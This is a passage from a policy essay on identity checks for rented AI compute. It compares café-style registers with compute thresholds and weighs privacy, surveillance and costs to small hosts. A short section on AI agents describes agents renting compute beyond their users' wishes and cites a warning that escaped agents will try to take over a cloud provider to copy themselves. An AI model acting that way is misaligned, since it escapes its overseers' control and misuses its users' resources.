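Suppose a reseller rents 4,000 H100s and divides them among 400 customers. The provider sees a single customer cross the threshold on day 73, although none of the 400 comes close to it. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would then ask about the subletting. That is useful, but the threshold model misses the reverse case, in which one customer buys through several resellers and no single company sees the total.

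*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers share information on a common platform and report each customer's total use to the US government twice a year. This would reveal customers who split their use across providers if the resellers took part and used the same identifier for the same customer. But a 100-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

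Under the café model, a reseller is a separate venue with its own licence and register. The police can trace an address from the provider to the reseller to the user, provided that the reseller is honest, is within their jurisdiction and still has the record. The model does not add up one customer's use across venues.

#### A thief uses a stolen but verified account

When a thief logs in to someone else's account, the identity on file is real but belongs to the victim. An internet café clerk who looked at every customer had a chance to notice the mismatch. The cloud equivalent would be a face scan at every login, which is possible for a cloud desktop but hardly for jobs that programs start automatically. If the thief gets past the check, a register like the cafés' would lead the police to the account's owner, though the login times and network addresses may help clear that person.

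Under the threshold model, a small theft of compute wouldn't trigger anything, but a large one might if an account that had only run finished models suddenly began to train one. In either case, the quickest sign of the theft is probably an unexpected charge on the victim's bill.

#### An AI agent rents compute for its user

If an AI agent uses its user's login and payment card to rent 20 chips for a task, the provider under the café model can identify the user, a real person who can answer for the account, but can't tell whether the user knew about the rental. Under the threshold model, 20 chips are too few to trigger a check. Even above the threshold, the agent would meet Egan and Heim's requirement for a legitimate legal entity, because its user is one.

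This is adequate while the agent does what its user wants. If it does not, the register gives the police a person to contact but little else. An agent could also break into a provider's systems instead of renting compute. Nanos and colleagues reproduce a warning from September 2026 by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that agents which escape control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Neither model covers a break-in, because the intruder is not a customer.

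### Finished models and downloaded weights

All five of these customers rent chips, but most people who use AI don't, so an identity check on compute does not reach them. When somebody asks a chatbot a question, the compute provider's customer is the AI company. Even complete provider records would not include the person asking, just as an internet provider's records identified the café's owner but not the people using its computers.

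Downloadable models are harder still. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the file and run it. The expensive part, which a threshold might have detected, is already over, and somebody else did it. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 100 billion parameters, a user would reach the threshold after:

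10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13 tokens

That is 50 trillion tokens, far more text than one person could use. A threshold a thousand times lower would still correspond to 50 billion tokens. A café-style check with no threshold would identify people who run the model on rented chips, but not people who run it on chips they own.

### Identity checks by AI companies

A company that runs its own model for customers resembles a café owner more than a compute provider does, because it can see each request, much as café staff could see customers' screens when they patrolled the room.

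AI companies have introduced identity checks without waiting for a law. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers who wanted its most advanced models through the API to verify their organisation with a government identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, a stricter limit than Alibaba Cloud's six accounts per card. Anthropic also asks some users for identity documents. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China, regardless of where the customer operates. The US government adopted a very similar ownership test for chips a year later.

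VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that the US rule proposed for cloud providers in 2024 could extend identity-check duties to companies that offer models through an API. VOVE ID sells identity checks and would benefit from that extension, and the proposal was mainly about raw computing power. For now, the checks differ between companies, and a user who dislikes one company's check can try another.

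Users can also buy access from someone who has already passed the identity check. A reseller opens accounts with an AI company and sells access to them, so its customers' requests all arrive under the reseller's name. The AI company can read the requests but doesn't know who sent them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, partly through services that resell access.

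Criminals also use resellers of AI access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Stricter identity checks at AI companies might make the resellers' business harder, much as detaining people who borrowed identity cards may have done in Wuhan. The checks would not stop attackers from using open models, and the agency did not say how many of the attacks relied on open models and how many on resellers.

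## Whether the costs would be acceptable: privacy, state power and small providers

Identity checks on rented compute might work and still be too expensive or do too much harm to privacy or freedom. The third premise is that the expense and harm would be acceptable. The best evidence on this is the comments the US Commerce Department received on its January 2024 proposal for such checks, because the commenters had a complete draft to criticise. Many commenters had an interest in the outcome, since cloud companies would have paid for the checks. The draft also covered every foreign account, including free trials, so some of the objections matter less for a scheme limited to the largest customers.

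### From tracing to censorship

Officials could use the café log to enforce every rule in Decree 363, including Article 14's ban on some political content. Records of compute customers could be used just as broadly. A government that first wanted them to trace cyberattacks may later use them to identify a customer who hosts a banned newspaper.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade body whose members include major cloud companies, warns that foreign governments might demand the records that resellers abroad would have to keep, or copy the American rule to target dissidents and journalists. China adopted its own real-name rule without an American example, so the fear of copying may be overstated. The fear about resellers is better founded, because the American rule would create records that might not otherwise exist.

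Supporters can reply that a law can limit how the record is used by listing the permitted uses, requiring a court's approval and punishing officials who go further. Article 23 did none of this, so the café log shows what can happen without such limits, but not that limits fail.

In 2020, Singapore's ministers promised that data from TraceTogether, a pandemic app, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data under general criminal procedure law, and they had already done so in a murder case. The promise failed because no statute backed it. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which still allowed more than ministers had promised.

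The American rule was gaining new uses before it was adopted. The 2021 order was aimed at tracing hackers, and within three years a second order had added reports on AI training. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) mentions that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued for including web hosting and domain registration, presumably with piracy in mind.

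A new rule may also weaken existing limits on government access to customer data. CDT (2024), a digital rights group in Washington, supports the proposal's aim but argues that part of it would have forced providers to break the law. Under the Stored Communications Act, the US government needs at least a subpoena to make a cloud provider hand over a customer's name, address or payment details, and may need a court order for network addresses. The proposal would have made providers send such details to the Commerce Department without a subpoena whenever they knew that a foreign customer might train a powerful model. CDT cites a former general counsel of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence who made the same argument. A joint industry letter on CCIA (2024)'s website also asked the government to clarify how the rule fits with the Act.

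The reply therefore holds only where a statute, and not just a regulator's assurance, sets the limits and later rules stay within them. This is possible, since phone companies and banks in many democracies keep identity records on roughly those terms.

### Lawful users, stolen passports and trade secrets

A journalist who runs an AI model on leaked documents, or a researcher who tests whether an open model will write malware, is doing lawful work that could look suspicious in a log. Some might not do it if they had to give their names. i2Coalition expects identity checks to make some users give up, lie about who they are or switch to foreign providers. It thinks people under repressive governments would suffer most, because as foreigners they would face the full check.

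Nobody seems to have measured this effect for rented compute. It is probably small for most customers, who have little anonymity to lose. According to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the official text of the proposal, providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. A bank card can be traced to a bank that has already checked the holder's identity. The rule would change much more for someone who pays in cryptocurrency because they fear their own government.

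Stored identity records also attract thieves, as South Korea found in 2011. GNI, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, expects both hackers and governments to target them. CDT adds that a rule meant for foreigners would leave many providers holding copies of Americans' passports, because providers would need to show an auditor that they had correctly separated foreign customers from American ones. CDT assumes that customers would have to prove citizenship or permanent residence. The proposal counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, though location is not much easier to prove online.

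Thefts of this kind could weaken the checks, because a hacker might use a passport scan stolen from one provider to get past the checks at another. CCIA quotes a warning from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, that KYC rules could enlarge the market for stolen identities.

For companies, the usage record may be more sensitive than the identity record. Under the 2024 proposal, a report on a training run would include its size and expected start and end dates, which would help a competitor guess when the company's next model is coming. i2Coalition says ownership details are often confidential too, and that resellers have good reason to keep their customer lists from the providers they buy from.

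Egan and Heim's threshold addresses part of the privacy concern, because it relies on billing records that the provider already has. But it does not cover what happens once those records leave the provider. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's CSET, expect allied countries to worry that information about their developers' models could reach the US government.

Under the proposal, providers would also have to report things they may not be able to see. i2Coalition says that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads, and wants them to be able to rely on what customers certify. Without that assurance, a cautious provider might start inspecting its customers' work, which would be more intrusive than the identity check. The definition of a reportable model made the problem worse. CDT, like Feldgoise and Dohmen, points out that the definition could cover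 most large language models, since most can write code.

### The bill for a small host and a large one

Fixed costs weigh more on small businesses, as they did on small cafés. For compute, the Commerce Department assumed that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39, and that a provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that required a check.

The table applies the department's low estimates to a host with 100 H100s and no foreign resellers, and its high estimates to a host with 10,000 H100s and some foreign resellers. If customers rent each chip 70 percent of the time at $2.15 an hour, the small host takes in about $1.3 million a year and the large one about $132 million.

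| | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign accounts a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Learning the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Designing the programme (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking customers | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Annual certificate | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Teaching foreign resellers (once) | None | $15,730 |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | None | $11,000 |
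| **First-year total** | **$21,741** | **$120,157** |
| Cost per new foreign account | $217 | $120 |
| Share of revenue | 1.6% | 0.09% |

The cost is 1.6 percent of the small host's revenue, 18 times the share the large host pays. That would be an annoyance but not a reason to close, and the cost halves after the first year.

i2Coalition considers these figures far too low. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up the checks, because sign-up systems built to take payments cannot compare a face with a passport. That is about three-quarters of the small host's annual revenue, but less than 1 percent of the large host's. i2Coalition also cites a survey in which banks put the cost of a KYC review at $500 to $4,500. At those prices, 100 reviews would cost the small host between $50,000 and $450,000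 a year.

The true cost probably lies somewhere between the two estimates. The $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed company that opposed the rule, and a bank's review of a corporate client usually goes well beyond proving identity. But the department's assumptions look too optimistic. Vast.ai alone claims more than 120,000 customers, so 1,000 new foreign accounts a year is a low ceiling, and providers would also have to work out which customers were American. If the set-up cost were only a quarter of i2Coalition's figure, the small host would still spend 19 percent of a year's revenue on it.

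The department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

Driving out small hosts would also make independent developers depend more on renting from their competitors, because the largest cloud companies build AI models themselves. These figures don't include that harm. A regulator might not mind having fewer companies to inspect, just as China's regulator didn't mind when it favoured café chains.

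An obvious remedy is to exempt small providers, but the department refused because hackers could then use the exempt providers. That reasoning seems right for a rule aimed at hackers, but it is much less persuasive for frontier training, because small providers don't have enough chips for it.

### Customers who leave

Several commenters expected customers to avoid the checks by renting from foreign companies. CDT thought some would end up with less secure hosts, which would increase the risk of abuse. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that American cloud companies could become less competitive. Feldgoise and Dohmen had the same concern about reports on AI training, and wanted the department to postpone them until allies had similar rules. They supported going ahead with the identity checks, though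 they accepted that hackers could switch to foreign hosts.

How easily a customer can leave depends on the size of the order. A hacker who needs one server can find another host in minutes, but a developer who needs 29,000 H100s has few alternatives while chips are scarce. The November 2026 rule narrows the choice further for large Chinese customers. A French developer who merely dislikes American reporting could still rent from a French host. If only one country checked every customer, many could therefore avoid the checks by renting abroad. Checks on frontier developers would be much harder to avoid, especially if the main allies adopted them too.

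### What supporters expect in return

Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends on the benefits. Egan and Heim hope that KYC would give the government warning of sudden advances in AI and help officials understand an industry they may have to regulate. It could also help them check whether leading developers keep their voluntary safety commitments.

Some supporters wanted the 2024 proposal to go further. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) objects that the department would mostly examine providers' written procedures and have few ways to check whether anyone followed them. It proposes that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year. This is sensible, because a café with excellent procedures could still have a register full of invented names. However, the sampling would send some customers' details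 to the government.

The benefit is least certain for tracing hackers. i2Coalition quotes NSTAC's conclusion that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also calls KYC ineffective at scale. Industry has an interest in saying so, but the evidence from cafés and SIM cards gives little reason to disagree. However, NSTAC was considering hackers, not companies that train frontier models, so its finding does not weaken most of Egan and Heim's case.

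Microsoft had earlier suggested KYC for compute, but in April 2024 it objected to the rule and asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

### Safeguards and what they give up

A high compute threshold would reduce the scheme's drawbacks most. BSA, a software industry group, suggested limiting the AI reports to very large training runs, such as those above 10^26 operations. Even with a threshold of 10^25, a host with 100 H100s could rent all of them to one customer for nearly eight years before having to check them, assuming 40 percent utilisation. The rule would not affect the journalist or the researcher. But it also would not catch hackers or most people who run downloaded models. Feldgoise and Dohmen say the right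 threshold is hard to choose.

Leaving the records with providers prevents officials from searching every customer at once. The 2024 proposal left ordinary identity records with providers. But no official would then notice a customer who had split one training run across three providers. Records kept by hundreds of providers could also leak from any one of them, though each leak would be smaller.

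Deleting customer files sooner limits what a thief can take. Suppose that a provider gains 1,000 foreign accounts a year and each stays open for a year. Under the proposal's two-year rule, it would hold about 3,000 customer files at any time, two-thirds of them for closed accounts. If it kept files for only 60 days after closure, it would hold about 1,160, but an investigator who arrived after those 60 days would find nothing. CDT suggests that providers destroy their copies of Americans' documents promptly after confirming the customer's status, which is a good compromise. The provider then has no passport scan to lose, although nobody can later re-examine a suspected forgery.

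Requiring a court's approval for access to customer records would rule out live feeds like Beijing's and make it harder for officials to browse for names, but it would also slow the pursuit of hackers. The Stored Communications Act is less strict. Investigators can get basic customer details with a subpoena, which often needs no judge, and the Act makes an exception when someone's life is in danger. Neither rule would bind a foreign government that wants a local reseller's records.

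Small hosts would gain most from a shared verification service that checks each customer once and confirms their identity to every host. If 100 hosts split a set-up cost of $1 million, each would pay $10,000, less than 1 percent of the small host's revenue. But the service would become the best target for thieves, and its operator could see where every customer signed up. China's network number has this drawback, and the state runs the service. The Institute for Security and Technology has studied another approach, in which providers work together to deter abuse and earn an exemption from the identity checks. This avoids collecting passports, but it would not reveal who is training a powerful model.

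The most private option is a proof that reveals only one fact. A trusted issuer, such as a company registry, checks the customer and signs a digital credential. The customer's software uses the credential to prove, for example, that the parent company is not in a listed country. The provider can confirm mathematically that the issuer signed the credential, without learning the customer's name.

Such proofs would suit the purpose of the November 2026 rule, which depends on ownership. They would not have satisfied the 2024 proposal, which requires a full legal name and an address, according to AGORA's copy. They also cannot be used to trace a customer unless someone can reverse them, and the customer's privacy then depends on whoever can do so. Customers could lend their credentials, as internet café customers lent their cards. The issuer would also need reliable ownership records, which the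 US register no longer provides for American companies.

Some of these safeguards conflict. A threshold requires somebody to add up a customer's use across providers, and separate records and anonymous proofs both make that difficult. One option would be to give each large customer its own code, used at every provider. A regulator could then add up the chip-hours under that code and ask a court for the customer's name only if the total passed the threshold.

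With an arrangement like that, the third premise looks plausible for frontier developers, because few companies would face the check, and those companies can afford it and are seldom anonymous anyway. It looks doubtful for a café-style check on everyone who rents a chip, because lawful users and small hosts would bear most of the burden, while a competent hacker would evade the check with a stolen passport or a foreign server.
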